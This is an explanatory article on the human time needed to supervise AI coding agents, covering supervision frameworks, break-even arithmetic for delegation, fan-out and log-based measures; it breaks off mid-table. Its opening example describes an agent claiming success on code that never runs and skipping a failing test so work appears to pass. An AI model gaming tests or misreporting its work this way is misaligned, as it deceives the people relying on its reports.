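# Supervision burden as a measure of how useful an AI agent is

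## What supervising an AI agent involves

Supervision burden is the human time and attention that a delegated task takes, from writing the request to accepting the result. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools, for instance to edit files, run programs or send messages. People give work to agents to save effort, so any effort they spend supervising them reduces the gain. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where people began using agents early.

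A developer who maintains a web shop might ask a coding agent to make it send password-reset emails. She writes a paragraph specifying what the email should contain, that the link must expire after an hour, and that the existing tests must pass. She watches the agent open files for a minute and then turns to her own mail. When the agent reports that it has finished, she reads the changes and finds that it has added a second email service, although the project already has one. She tells it to use the existing service. The agent reports success again, but no email arrives when she tries the feature, because the new function is never called. She reports the failure. On the third attempt the email arrives, but the agent has marked a failing test to be skipped, so she tells it to restore the test and fix the code. The fourth version works. She corrects a typo in the subject line by hand, checks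 the email a last time, and adds a line to the project's instruction file naming the email service to use.

The agent wrote nearly all of the code. The developer specified the task, watched the start of the run, checked the result five times, wrote three corrections, made one repair and recorded one rule for the future. The case is invented, but its three errors are based on complaints from Reddit users that Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected in *Babysitting AI Agents*.

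### Basic terms

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines agents as systems that plan and act on their own towards a user's goal, and excludes software that only completes code as the programmer types.

Delegation means giving an agent a task and some freedom over how to do it. Mittal and colleagues regard that freedom as unavoidable, since people give instructions in ordinary language and leave most details open. The developer with the web shop never said which email service to use, so the agent had to choose one, and it chose wrongly.

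A turn is one user message and everything the agent does before it stops. A session is a connected series of turns between one user and an agent. The password-reset task took one session of four turns, one for the request and three for corrections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, who interrupted or corrected the agent on about half of their prompts. The median turn with the coding agent Claude Code in this collection lasted about 20 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

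### Burden and capability

An agent can be capable of a task and still require more of its user's attention than the task was worth. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who watches over most of the agent's actions and finds that the whole process takes several times longer than doing the job alone. Delegation saves time only if supervising the agent takes less time than doing the work. Tests of the finished code do not measure supervision time, so an agent can pass its developers' evaluations without being useful to the person who gave it the job.

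*SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark by Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues, tests coding agents with a simulated user who begins with incomplete instructions, reveals further requirements as the session goes on, inspects the agent's files and asks for revisions. Coding benchmarks usually give the agent a complete description of the task. The strongest models' success rates roughly halve with the simulated user, even though the implementation tasks and final tests are the same. Because the user is a program, the experiment doesn't measure how much time a person would spend supervising the agent. But the result is evidence that success on complete instructions is a poor guide to how an agent will do with someone who explains the job piece by piece.

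Watching an agent less moves the work of checking it to other points in the task, according to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026). Before the run, someone has to decide what the agent may do and which actions need confirmation. During the run, the system must keep enough evidence for a person to notice that something has gone wrong. Afterwards, someone validates the result and repairs unintended effects, often starting from a short summary that can hide the decisive step.

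### Sheridan's supervisory control

The programmer's role as supervisor is fairly new. Earlier AI tools suggested a line or a short block of code, and the programmer accepted, edited or dismissed each suggestion. An agent may run for many minutes and change many files, so the programmer now directs and judges a long stretch of work that she did not do herself.

Operators of aircraft, power plants and industrial robots went through a similar change decades earlier. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied it as supervisory control. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) defines this as a person interpreting events with a computer's help and giving subgoals to a computer, which then pursues them automatically. The name comes from the similarity to managing staff, who turn a manager's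 general directions into detailed actions and report back in summary.

Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five stages:

- Plan: decide what the machine should do, including its subgoals and when it should stop.
- Teach: turn the plan into instructions that the machine can execute.
- Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
- Intervene: break in to stop a task, start another, or take over by hand.
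- Learn: draw on the experience to plan better next time.

These stages form loops that run at different speeds. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) places the fastest loop inside monitoring, where the operator observes and adjusts at very short intervals. A slower loop leads from intervening back to teaching, and the slowest leads from learning back to planning. The report, which came out of a workshop of nine specialists, also contains an early description of supervision burden. An operator who doubts the system may spend a lot of extra time checking its low-level functions, and beyond some point will prefer to do the task unaided and will do it more efficiently that way.

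### Seven stages for coding agents

Sheridan's framework was based on machines that largely executed goals or instructions set by people, whereas a coding agent also works out how to do the job. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues examined how the five stages carry over to such agents by observing 19 developers who regularly used them and had at least three years of professional or graduate research experience. Each developer brought a task from a real project, such as moving a blog to another database or fixing order bugs in a trading system, and worked on it for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud. They then spent about half an hour diagramming their own supervision as stages and loops. The researchers built a first version of their framework from eight sessions and compared it with each of the other eleven, which led them to drop one stage and add one loop.

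The result has seven stages:

| Stage | What the developer does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits, success criteria and approach, often over several drafts | Monitor or Wait |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes during the run | Review, or back to Plan if something is fundamentally wrong |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Review, or a return to Monitor |
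| Review | Compares the finished work with the intention | Teach, Manual Fix, Update Assets, or the next task |
| Teach | Sends the agent a correction | Monitor or Wait, then Review |
| Manual Fix | Makes the correction by hand | Review |
| Update Assets | Records lessons in files that guide later work (optional) | The next Plan |

Teaching is a smaller part of supervision than in Sheridan's framework. Developers write their plans in ordinary language, so the plan is also the agent's first instruction, and the Teach stage includes only corrections. Some of what developers learn is now kept in files that the agent can read, rather than in their memory. Wait is a separate stage because developers insisted that it differs from monitoring. One used the time to plan and start further work, and another sometimes watched YouTube.

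Park and colleagues also call Review a new stage, because Sheridan treated such assessment as part of monitoring. That is true of the five-stage version, but Sheridan's own 1984 paper lists discovering when the machine fails or completes its task as a separate activity between monitoring and intervening. Review of an agent's work goes further, because the developer has to judge whether a task that looks complete is the one she meant.

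The password-reset job passes through all seven stages. Writing the paragraph is Plan, the first minute is Monitor, and the time spent on other mail is Wait. The developer finds the second email service in Review and sends her correction in Teach. The agent then runs again and she reviews its work again. This cycle happens twice more, once for the function that was never called and once for the skipped test. Correcting the typo is Manual Fix, which leads to a last Review. Adding the new line to the instruction file is Update Assets.

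Each correction takes the developer from Review to Teach, through another run, and back to Review. The correction may be only one sentence long, but checking the result can take more work, because the agent may have changed other parts of the code while fixing the fault. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they feel they must review all the code again after every fix. The developer's three corrections therefore led to three more reviews.

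Each pass through the loop may not bring the work closer to the goal. Baumann and colleagues show a session in which the agent repeatedly changed the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections. A developer quoted by Park and colleagues describes long sessions in which the agent builds on its own earlier assumptions with each fix, so that correction itself causes drift. Developers can leave the loop through Manual Fix, which they choose when the change is small or when they expect more prompting to take longer than making the change themselves.

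Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers and found a broadly similar picture. They distinguish settings and standing instructions prepared before a task, planning done jointly with the agent, monitoring during the run, and review afterwards. Their participants talked most about review and rarely monitored a run closely, perhaps because they had already cut the work into small tasks that finished quickly. The agreement between the two studies is only limited evidence. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked developers what they do before, during and after a run, and 12 of the 17 worked at the same company. Park and colleagues explained Sheridan's stages to their participants before asking them to draw their own, and acknowledge that this may have influenced the diagrams. Their study also had only 19 people working for 40 minutes each, so it reveals little about projects that last for weeks.

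### What supervision demands, and how developers shift the effort

For the second part of their study, Park and colleagues gathered 41,757 public Reddit posts from three developer communities, dated between May and August 2026. They used a language model to mark passages about any of the seven stages. They then took the threads with the most marked passages and removed one that mainly promoted a product, which left 102 threads with 12,912 comments.

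This selection favours people who have a lot to say about supervision, so it is useful for learning what such work can consist of but a poor guide to how common it is among ordinary users. In the 30 threads that the researchers read first, they tagged 366 of 1,114 passages as Review and 40 as Manual Fix. These counts reflect what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time.

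Developers face three demands at several stages. They have to keep the work aligned with what they intended, since agents may alter the criteria, make assumptions or add work that nobody requested. They also have to enforce standards beyond whether a feature works. Developers complain of repetitive and overly defensive code even when the tests pass. Finally, they have to keep understanding a codebase that they no longer write themselves. Some read the code after each run for this reason, and some still write the difficult architectural parts by hand.

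Developers respond by shifting their effort in three ways. Many spend more effort on planning. They ask the agent to interview them about missing details, or have one model draft a plan and another criticise it. They list what the agent must not touch, and define in advance what counts as finished. For the web shop, an instruction to add no new services would probably have prevented the first correction. Developers say that a strong plan lets them leave the agent alone for longer and correct it less. Park and colleagues did not test this claim in the study, and name it as a question for later experiments.

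Other agents can take over part of the checking. Some developers have code reviewed by a model from a different company than the model that wrote it, because they expect the two to miss different problems. Others run separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity. Developers also use hooks, small programs that run automatically at a fixed point, for example to test the code after each edit, so these checks don't depend on the model following an instruction. A human usually still reviews what is left after the automatic checks, and developers continue to do some of the work themselves. A tiny change can take longer to describe than to make, and one developer periodically rewrites a risky function without the agent to keep a mental map of the code.

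Developers turn guidance they keep repeating into written instructions and tools they can reuse. One keeps a file of the agent's mistakes and requires the agent to add to it. Another got tired of writing the same review comments and built a program that checks for the fault before code is saved to the project. Some files are for the developer's own use, such as a note of the current state and next steps to read after a break. All of these aids take time to write and update, which offsets part of the effort they save in later sessions.

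## When delegating a task saves time

Five quantities are enough for a first estimate of whether delegating a task will save time:

- D, the time to do the task oneself
- s, the time to specify it for the agent
- r, the time to review one attempt
- c, the time to write one correction
- p, the chance that an attempt is acceptable

The simplest version of the calculation treats p as the same for every attempt and assumes that the user always recognises a faulty result.

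### The break-even rule

The user specifies the task once and then needs 1/p attempts on average, just as someone throwing a die needs six throws on average to get a four. She reviews every attempt and writes a correction after every attempt except the last. Her expected time is therefore:

s + r/p + c(1/p − 1)

Delegation saves time when this total is less than D, which happens when:

p > (r + c)/(D − s + c)

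Suppose the developer with the web shop has a job that would take her an hour. Specifying it takes 5 minutes, each review takes 10, and each correction takes 5.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average number of attempts | Specifying | Reviewing | Correcting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 5 min | 11 min | 1 min | 17 min |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 min | 20 min | 5 min | 30 min |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5 min | 40 min | 15 min | 60 min |
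| 0.2 | 5 | 5 min | 50 min | 20 min | 75 min |

She breaks even at 0.25. The total rises by only 13 minutes from 0.9 to 0.5, but by 45 minutes from 0.5 to 0.2. Reviewing takes most of the time in every row.

Even an agent that always succeeded would take 15 minutes of her time, so a better model could make her at most four times as fast on this job. Lijo (2026) states more generally in *Counting the Bandages* that the time spent specifying, waiting and checking limits the speedup, however accurate the model is.

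*Management as AI superpower*, a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick in the newsletter One Useful Thing, explains the same trade-off without algebra. Mollick compares the time a task takes by hand with the time to request, wait for and evaluate an AI's output, possibly several times. For a one-hour task that takes 30 minutes to check, he advises delegating only if success is very likely. With the developer's other figures unchanged, the break-even chance of success is 0.58, and even a 0.9 chance saves her only 21 minutes. For a ten-hour task with the same review time, the break-even chance would be about 0.06. In practice the difference between the two tasks is smaller, because longer tasks usually take longer to check and agents fail at them more often.

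### When to stop correcting

An agent that has failed is often less likely to succeed on the next attempt, if only because the failure suggests that the task is hard for it. Suppose the developer's agent succeeds half the time on the first attempt and a tenth of the time on each later one. She spends 15 minutes specifying the job and reviewing the first attempt. If it fails and she keeps correcting the agent until it succeeds, she needs ten more attempts on average, at 15 minutes each. Her expected total is 15 + 0.5 × 150 = 90 minutes, half an hour more than doing the job by hand.

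If she instead takes over after the first failure, the expected total is 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes. The agent and the task are the same in both cases, so whether delegation saves her 15 minutes or adds 30 depends only on when she gives up. If she persists, about one time in six she would spend 165 minutes and still have no acceptable result.

Another attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success, multiplied by the time it would take to finish by hand from that point, is greater than r + c. For the developer, another correction takes 15 minutes and saves 60 if it works, so its chance of success must be above 0.25. With a one-in-ten chance, it saves only 6 minutes on average, less than the 15 it takes. The time she has already spent shouldn't affect the decision.

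If she could repair the failed attempt herself in 20 minutes, the next attempt would need a 75% chance of success to be worth asking for. This explains why developers, including those Park and colleagues observed, make small changes by hand.

Being able to stop also affects whether she should delegate in the first place. If she gives the agent one attempt and then takes over, delegating saves time on average when p is greater than (s + r)/D, and the most time she can lose is s + r. A low chance of success on later attempts is therefore no reason to rule out the first.

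### What a review is worth

Reviewers miss faults, and a review that misses many of them may not be worth its time. Checking pays when it takes less time than:

error rate × detection rate × loss from an undetected error

The loss here is the time the user saves by catching an error early, so it excludes repair time she would spend either way. Suppose one result in ten contains an error that would waste eight hours if it went unnoticed. A review that catches 60% of such errors saves 28.8 minutes on average, and one that catches 20% saves 9.6. The developer's ten-minute review therefore saves much more time than it takes in the first case and slightly less in the second.

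A careless reviewer also appears to save more time. With p at 0.5 and perfect review, the developer spends 30 minutes. If she catches only 60% of faulty attempts, she needs fewer corrections and finishes in about 21 minutes on average, but 29% of the results she accepts are faulty.

Lijo calls these two ways of counting the stopwatch view and the ledger view. The stopwatch view counts only the time until the user hands over the result, while the ledger view also counts the errors that get through. To connect them, Lijo divides the time saved per task by the additional errors per task. This gives the most time an error can waste before the tool is no longer worthwhile. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worthwhile only if an error wastes less than 600 minutes. The developer's 21-minute result saves 39 minutes compared with working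 by hand. If her own work would have been faultless, delegating is worthwhile only when an undetected fault wastes less than about 135 minutes.

How long to check an agent's work depends on how soon further checking stops finding errors. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†), where q is the agent's error rate and q† is the rate below which checking no longer saves time. This threshold equals κ divided by the extra time an error takes if it is missed rather than repaired. If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with later, the threshold is about 0.85%. The best checking time is then about 12 minutes for an agent with a 10% error rate and less than one minute for an agent with a 1% error rate.

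In this model, about 0.85% of results contain an undetected error in both cases. The user checks a better agent less, so she saves time, but the quality of the accepted work stays the same until the agent's error rate falls below that 0.85% threshold. The exact result depends on the assumed search curve and fails when Lijo substitutes other curves. It also requires the user to know the agent's error rate. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent has reached the threshold would take 352 audited results with no errors.

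A user loses more time by overestimating an agent's reliability than by underestimating it. Someone who thinks the agent is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of visible work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once the additional errors are counted. Underestimating its reliability by the same factor wastes only 7 minutes.

Lijo tested the effect of overconfidence on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that checked short financial briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. The reviewer's prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each undetected error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average whenever more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. The actual rate was 30%. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs,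 and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. The experiment used one model, with the times written into its prompt, so it supports the arithmetic but is not evidence about how people check.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) considers a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check the result. It shows that a very small difference in the ability to detect errors can change which option is best. For example, suppose that 30% of an agent's results are faulty, that the worker loses 300 minutes to each undetected fault, and that the task takes 60 minutes by hand. Specifying the task takes 5 minutes and checking the result takes 10, and the worker redoes any result in which she finds a fault.

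Delegating without checking takes 95 minutes on average. With checking, delegation takes about 62 minutes for a worker who detects 60% of faults and 58 for one who detects 65%. The first worker saves time by doing the task by hand, and the second by delegating it. Their expected times are nearly equal, but their employer may see a large difference in faulty results. If work done by hand is faultless, the share of faulty results is zero for the first worker and 10.5% for the second.

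Huang and colleagues also separate the worker's interests from her employer's. If the reviewer in the earlier example, with a 10% error rate and an eight-hour loss, bears only a quarter of that loss, catching 60% of errors is worth 7.2 minutes to her. She then has no reason to spend ten minutes on the review, although it is worth 28.8 minutes overall. She may skip it even if she is careful and judges the agent correctly.

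### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

Software designers have long compared a probability with the consequences of being right and wrong. Eric Horvitz applied this idea in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read incoming email and offered to create appointments. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, then chose whether to act, ask or do nothing.

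Without the option of asking, there are four possible outcomes, since the program either acts or doesn't and the user either wants the service or doesn't. Horvitz assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user, and weights the utilities by their probabilities. Acting is the better choice above a threshold:

p* = cost of an unwanted action/(cost of an unwanted action + benefit of a wanted action)

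The rule for a single attempt by an agent has the same form. A failed attempt wastes s + r, and a successful one saves D − s − r. These add up to D, so the threshold for p is (s + r)/D. But p is the probability that the agent will succeed, whereas Horvitz's probability concerns what the user wants. In LookOut, the program also made the decision instead of the user.

The program can also ask the user before acting. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but less useful than doing what the user wanted. Suppose acting correctly and correctly doing nothing each have a utility of 1, either mistake has a utility of 0, and a question has a utility of 0.8 when the user wants the action and 0.7 when she doesn't. The program should then do nothing if the probability that she wants the action is below about 27%, act if it is above about 78%, and ask in between.

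The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should require more certainty before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, going without a service she wants is worse, which lowers the threshold. LookOut let users set the utilities or specify the two thresholds directly.

Horvitz's rule covers one decision at a time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, point out that it does not extend to long tasks, where each step depends on earlier ones and a mistake becomes more serious as the agent builds on it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes 30 steps without an error only 21% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents, most followed the same cycle of checking the outcome, looking for the step where it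 had gone wrong, correcting that step and having the agent redo everything after it. A fixed value for c therefore leaves out the effort of finding the error and repeating work when a correction comes late.

### Neglect time and fan-out

A user who can leave an agent alone may be able to supervise several at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), proposed a way to estimate how many robots one person can operate. Neglect time is how long a robot remains acceptably effective after the user stops paying attention to it. Interaction time is how long she must then spend with it before she can leave it again. Fan-out is the number of robots she can keep working:

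fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time)/interaction time

An agent that works unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention takes up a fifth of the user's time, so she can run five at once. If it needs 10 minutes of attention, it takes up a third of her time and she can run only three.

Neglect time includes only the time an agent spends doing useful work unsupervised. An agent that goes wrong after two minutes has a short neglect time, even if it keeps running for another twenty. Making a robot slower can lengthen its neglect time without making it more useful. More autonomy doesn't always help either, because preparing elaborate instructions for a robot can take more time than the robot saves by working alone.

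The formula gives only an upper bound, for several reasons. Agents rarely need attention at evenly spaced times, so some sit idle while the user is busy with another. There may not be enough separate work for all of them. The user also has to decide which agent to attend to, and remember or rediscover what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that regaining this context limits fan-out more than anything else. Interaction time therefore grows as the user adds agents. If running five agents raises it from 5 minutes to 7, the possible fan-out falls below four.

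Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze for targets. In one experiment, eight people each had 18 robots available. They kept an average of 1.5 active when the robots could only move straight ahead until they met an obstacle, 2.9 when the robots bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots planned routes around them. The interface was the same in all three cases, and the estimated effort per interaction barely changed. This fits the theory that people could keep more of the capable robots active because those robots needed attention less often.

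Olsen and Wood had earlier tried to predict fan-out from how long each type of robot could run before it got stuck. This failed because people didn't leave the robots alone for that long. They stepped in when they saw trouble coming, and gave short instructions when they didn't trust a robot to find its own way. So Olsen and Wood switched to measuring how long a robot worked between commands. Any estimate based only on how long an agent can run would have the same problem.

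Another experiment varied the robots' speed. On average, participants kept 1.6 of the fastest bouncing robots active and 4.4 of the slowest. The estimated effort per interaction was 40% higher with the slowest robots, which is consistent with monitoring and switching taking more effort as more robots are active. Olsen and Wood calculated effort from fan-out and activity time, so this is indirect evidence.

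Fan-out also counts working agents, not accepted results. Five agents on a 25-minute cycle produce five attempts per cycle, but if only a fifth are acceptable, the user gets one finished result for 25 minutes of continuous supervision. Adding agents speeds up only the part of the work that doesn't need her. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) compares this to Amdahl's law, which describes how much adding processors can speed up a computation. If a quarter of a job requires human judgement, five agents can make the whole job at most 2.5 times as fast, and no number of agents can make it more than four times as fast. A user with plenty of routine work can still complete more of it in the same time.

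### Review and redoing in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies similar arithmetic to office work. The benchmark, from OpenAI, consists of tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Experts compare a model's output with an experienced professional's without being told which is which. For 220 of the tasks, the paper estimates how much time and money a professional would save by trying a model first.

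On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to complete one of these tasks and 109 minutes to assess a model's output. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce an output, and graders preferred it to the expert's 39% of the time. The estimate uses this win rate as the chance of success. If the expert tries the model once and does the task themselves when the output fails, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast. The estimate for repeated attempts assumes that the expert keeps generating and reviewing outputs until one is good enough.

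| Model | Win rate | Speedup counting only the model's running time | Speedup with one attempt | Speedup with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

Delegating a task here saves time if the model's win rate is above about 28%, which is the time for one attempt and its review divided by 404 minutes. GPT-4o's win rate is well below this, so using it slows the professional down, and repeated attempts slow them down further. The other three models are above the threshold, and repeated attempts with them save more time than a single one. The cost estimates are slightly better than the time estimates. GPT-5 makes the work 1.18 times cheaper with one attempt and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated attempts.

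Several assumptions make the estimates too pessimistic. The calculation counts an output as a failure unless it beats the professional's, and assumes the professional redoes every failure from scratch. When other experts assessed a sample of GPT-5's losing outputs, they most often rated the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and only about 29% of their ratings were bad or catastrophic. If only the bad or catastrophic outputs needed redoing, the same formula would give a speedup of about 2.2 with one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues also expect professionals to improve their prompts after a failure and to get faster at reviewing. The 109 minutes come from graders who had to rank at least two outputs and justify their choices, which probably takes longer than reviewing one.

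Other assumptions favour the model. The calculation assumes that review is perfect and leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes, as well as the time spent writing the request and any corrections. GDPval's prompts already contain the context that a real user would have to assemble. The estimate for repeated attempts applies the average win rate to every task. If half the tasks had a 68% chance of success and the other half 10%, the average would still be 39%, but the professional would need an average of 5.7 attempts per task instead of 2.6, and would take longer than working without the model.

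Lijo recalculated the GPT-5 estimate in October 2026 without assuming that failed outputs need a complete redo. If repairing a failed output takes between zero and the full 404 minutes, the speedup from one attempt is between 1.12 and 3.56. Review time mostly determines the upper limit. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, a figure that counts only the model's running time.

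Better models have since raised the chance of success. One Useful Thing reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals 72% of the time, and estimates an average saving of three hours on a seven-hour task with an hour of review. Those figures give a saving of about four hours, before any time spent on the prompt. The calculation gives three hours if review takes 109 minutes, which is GDPval's own figure.

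### What the arithmetic leaves out

The break-even rule includes the user's working time but not the time she spends waiting. If each of the agent's attempts runs for 20 minutes and half of them succeed, the developer works for 30 minutes on average but gets her result after 70. The delay matters little if she has something else to do and the job isn't urgent. If she spends the wait watching the agent, delegating takes her longer than the hour she would need to do the work herself.

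If she does other work while the agent runs, she needs time to remember where she was each time she comes back. If this takes 5 minutes per attempt, her expected time at a 0.5 chance of success rises from 30 minutes to 40, and the break-even chance rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

The rule also treats each task in isolation, although the user may learn something that helps with the next one. Half an hour spent writing better instructions may be more than the developer saves on a single task. But if the instructions raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 on similar tasks, they save her about 13 minutes each time, and she recovers the half hour by the third task. Delegation can also make later tasks harder, because a developer who no longer knows her own code well will need longer to review it or to take over when the agent fails.

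Finally, some users could not do the task without the agent. Mollick taught a four-day course in which students, few of whom had ever written code, used agents to build prototypes of new products, and most of the prototypes had a working core feature. For these students D was extremely large, so almost any chance of success would pass the break-even test. For them, it is more useful to compare the value of the result with the time they spend on it, or the agent with a hired programmer. Review is also harder for them, because someone who could not have written the code may be unable to find its faults.

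## Measuring supervision in records of real use

To apply the break-even rule, a user needs to know how long she spends specifying, reviewing and correcting. Coding agents keep detailed logs of messages, actions and timestamps, but these don't record how long the user worked. The logs show that the developer with the web shop sent four messages, but not whether she spent the minutes in between reading code or answering mail. Researchers therefore estimate supervision from events that are logged, such as a user stopping the agent or sending a correction.

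### The log measures

An interruption occurs when the user stops the agent while it is working. Pushback is a message in which the user corrects or rejects the agent's work, or reports that it failed. A clarification request occurs when the agent stops to ask the user a question. Many agents also show approval prompts to request permission before taking a particular action. The auto-approve setting lets the agent act without these prompts.

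| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per turn | Turns that the user stops early, divided by all turns | Corrections after the agent has finished |
| Pushback per turn | Messages that correct, reject or report a failure, divided by all user messages | Faults that the user misses or repairs by hand |
| Interventions per session | Number of times the user steps in, averaged over sessions | Length of the session and effort per intervention |
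| Clarification requests | Turns in which the agent asks a question, divided by all turns | Whether the question was necessary |
| Auto-approve share | Sessions without approval prompts, divided by all sessions | Whether the user watches the agent anyway |
| Time between stops | Time from the start of a turn until the agent stops | Whether the agent's work was useful |
| Code survival | Agent-written lines in the saved version, divided by lines the agent wrote | Whether anyone read the lines before saving them |

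In the password-reset session, three of the developer's four messages were pushback, a rate of 75%. She never interrupted the agent, and it never asked her a question. These figures leave out her five checks of the result, which probably took most of her time. If she had overlooked the skipped test, she would have sent two corrections in three messages, and her pushback rate would have fallen to 67% even though the result would have been worse.

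Comparisons between users also depend on whether corrections are counted per session or per turn. A user who corrects the agent four times in a 20-turn session intervenes twice as often per session as someone who corrects it twice in a five-turn session, but half as often per turn.

### Anthropic's study of autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. Some come from Claude Code, its coding agent, where Anthropic can follow a session from beginning to end. The others come from its API, which other companies use to build on its models, and where Anthropic sees only separate tool calls. The researchers could not read the records because of privacy rules, so they had Claude classify them.

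Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. On this reading, people who turn off approval prompts may still be paying attention.

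Other explanations are possible. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in auto-approve may come from people discovering the setting. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more correction. Users who reached 750 sessions may also have differed from ordinary users from the start. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so they had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time Anthropic published the study in February 2026.

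A user can interrupt a larger share of turns but interrupt less often for the same amount of work, if each turn contains more actions. Suppose she interrupts 5% of turns when each contains 5 actions, and later 9% when each contains 12. Her interruptions have fallen from one per 100 actions to about one per 133.

On the API, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

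The study's only evidence linking supervision to results comes from Anthropic employees. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with a better agent needing less supervision. But the employees were also gaining experience with the tool, and they know it far better than most customers. The count of interventions also doesn't include the time they spent reviewing.

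Claude also grouped the reasons for stops, using samples of 500,000 user interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
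| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An interruption is an unreliable sign that the agent failed. Only about a third of interruptions supplied context or corrections, and in 14% the user had enough help or wanted to take over. Many of the agent's own stops also have little to do with uncertainty. For example, an agent without a password has to ask for one however well it understands the task.

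### Pushback and code survival in SWE-chat

Anthropic's interruption rate leaves out everything users write after the agent has finished. The SWE-chat collection by Baumann and colleagues includes these messages and records what happened to the code. In its Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the total, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%. Together, interruptions and pushback affected 50.2% of prompts. The agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns.

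So pushback is about ten times as common as interruption, but the category is broad. It includes messages such as "on second thought, skip the tests", where the user has changed her mind and the agent has made no mistake. A small language model labelled the messages, and in a sample of 100, its labels matched human experts' judgments of whether a message was pushback 79% of the time. If its error rate was the same for pushback and other messages, the true rate of pushback would be about 43%.

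Most sessions can succeed even when pushback is frequent. Another model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions received at least 50. Pushback also varies with the type of work. It reached 74% in a group of prompts about user interfaces, where people often have to see a result before they know whether it's what they wanted.

Of all the code that agents wrote, 59.4% survived into the saved project. Excluding lines that the agent itself replaced before finishing raises the survival rate to 65.4%. For example, if an agent writes 120 lines and replaces 20 of them, and the user then keeps 70, the first measure gives 58% and the second 70%. The first is a better guide to wasted work, and the second to how much of the agent's finished output users accept. Most of the loss came from users deleting code, which removed about 30% of what the agents wrote.

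Deleted lines may still have been useful, for instance if the user rewrote the same idea in another file. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that 92 did not reappear in any form, so this is fairly rare.

They also divide sessions by who wrote the saved code. In human-only sessions, people wrote all of it and used the agent for other help, such as explaining code or finding errors. In vibe coding sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of it. Sessions in between are called collaborative.

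| Coding mode | Share of sessions | Agent's code that survived | Security flaws introduced per 1,000 lines | Median session time per 100 saved lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 25.0% | n/a | 0.12 | 7.6 min |
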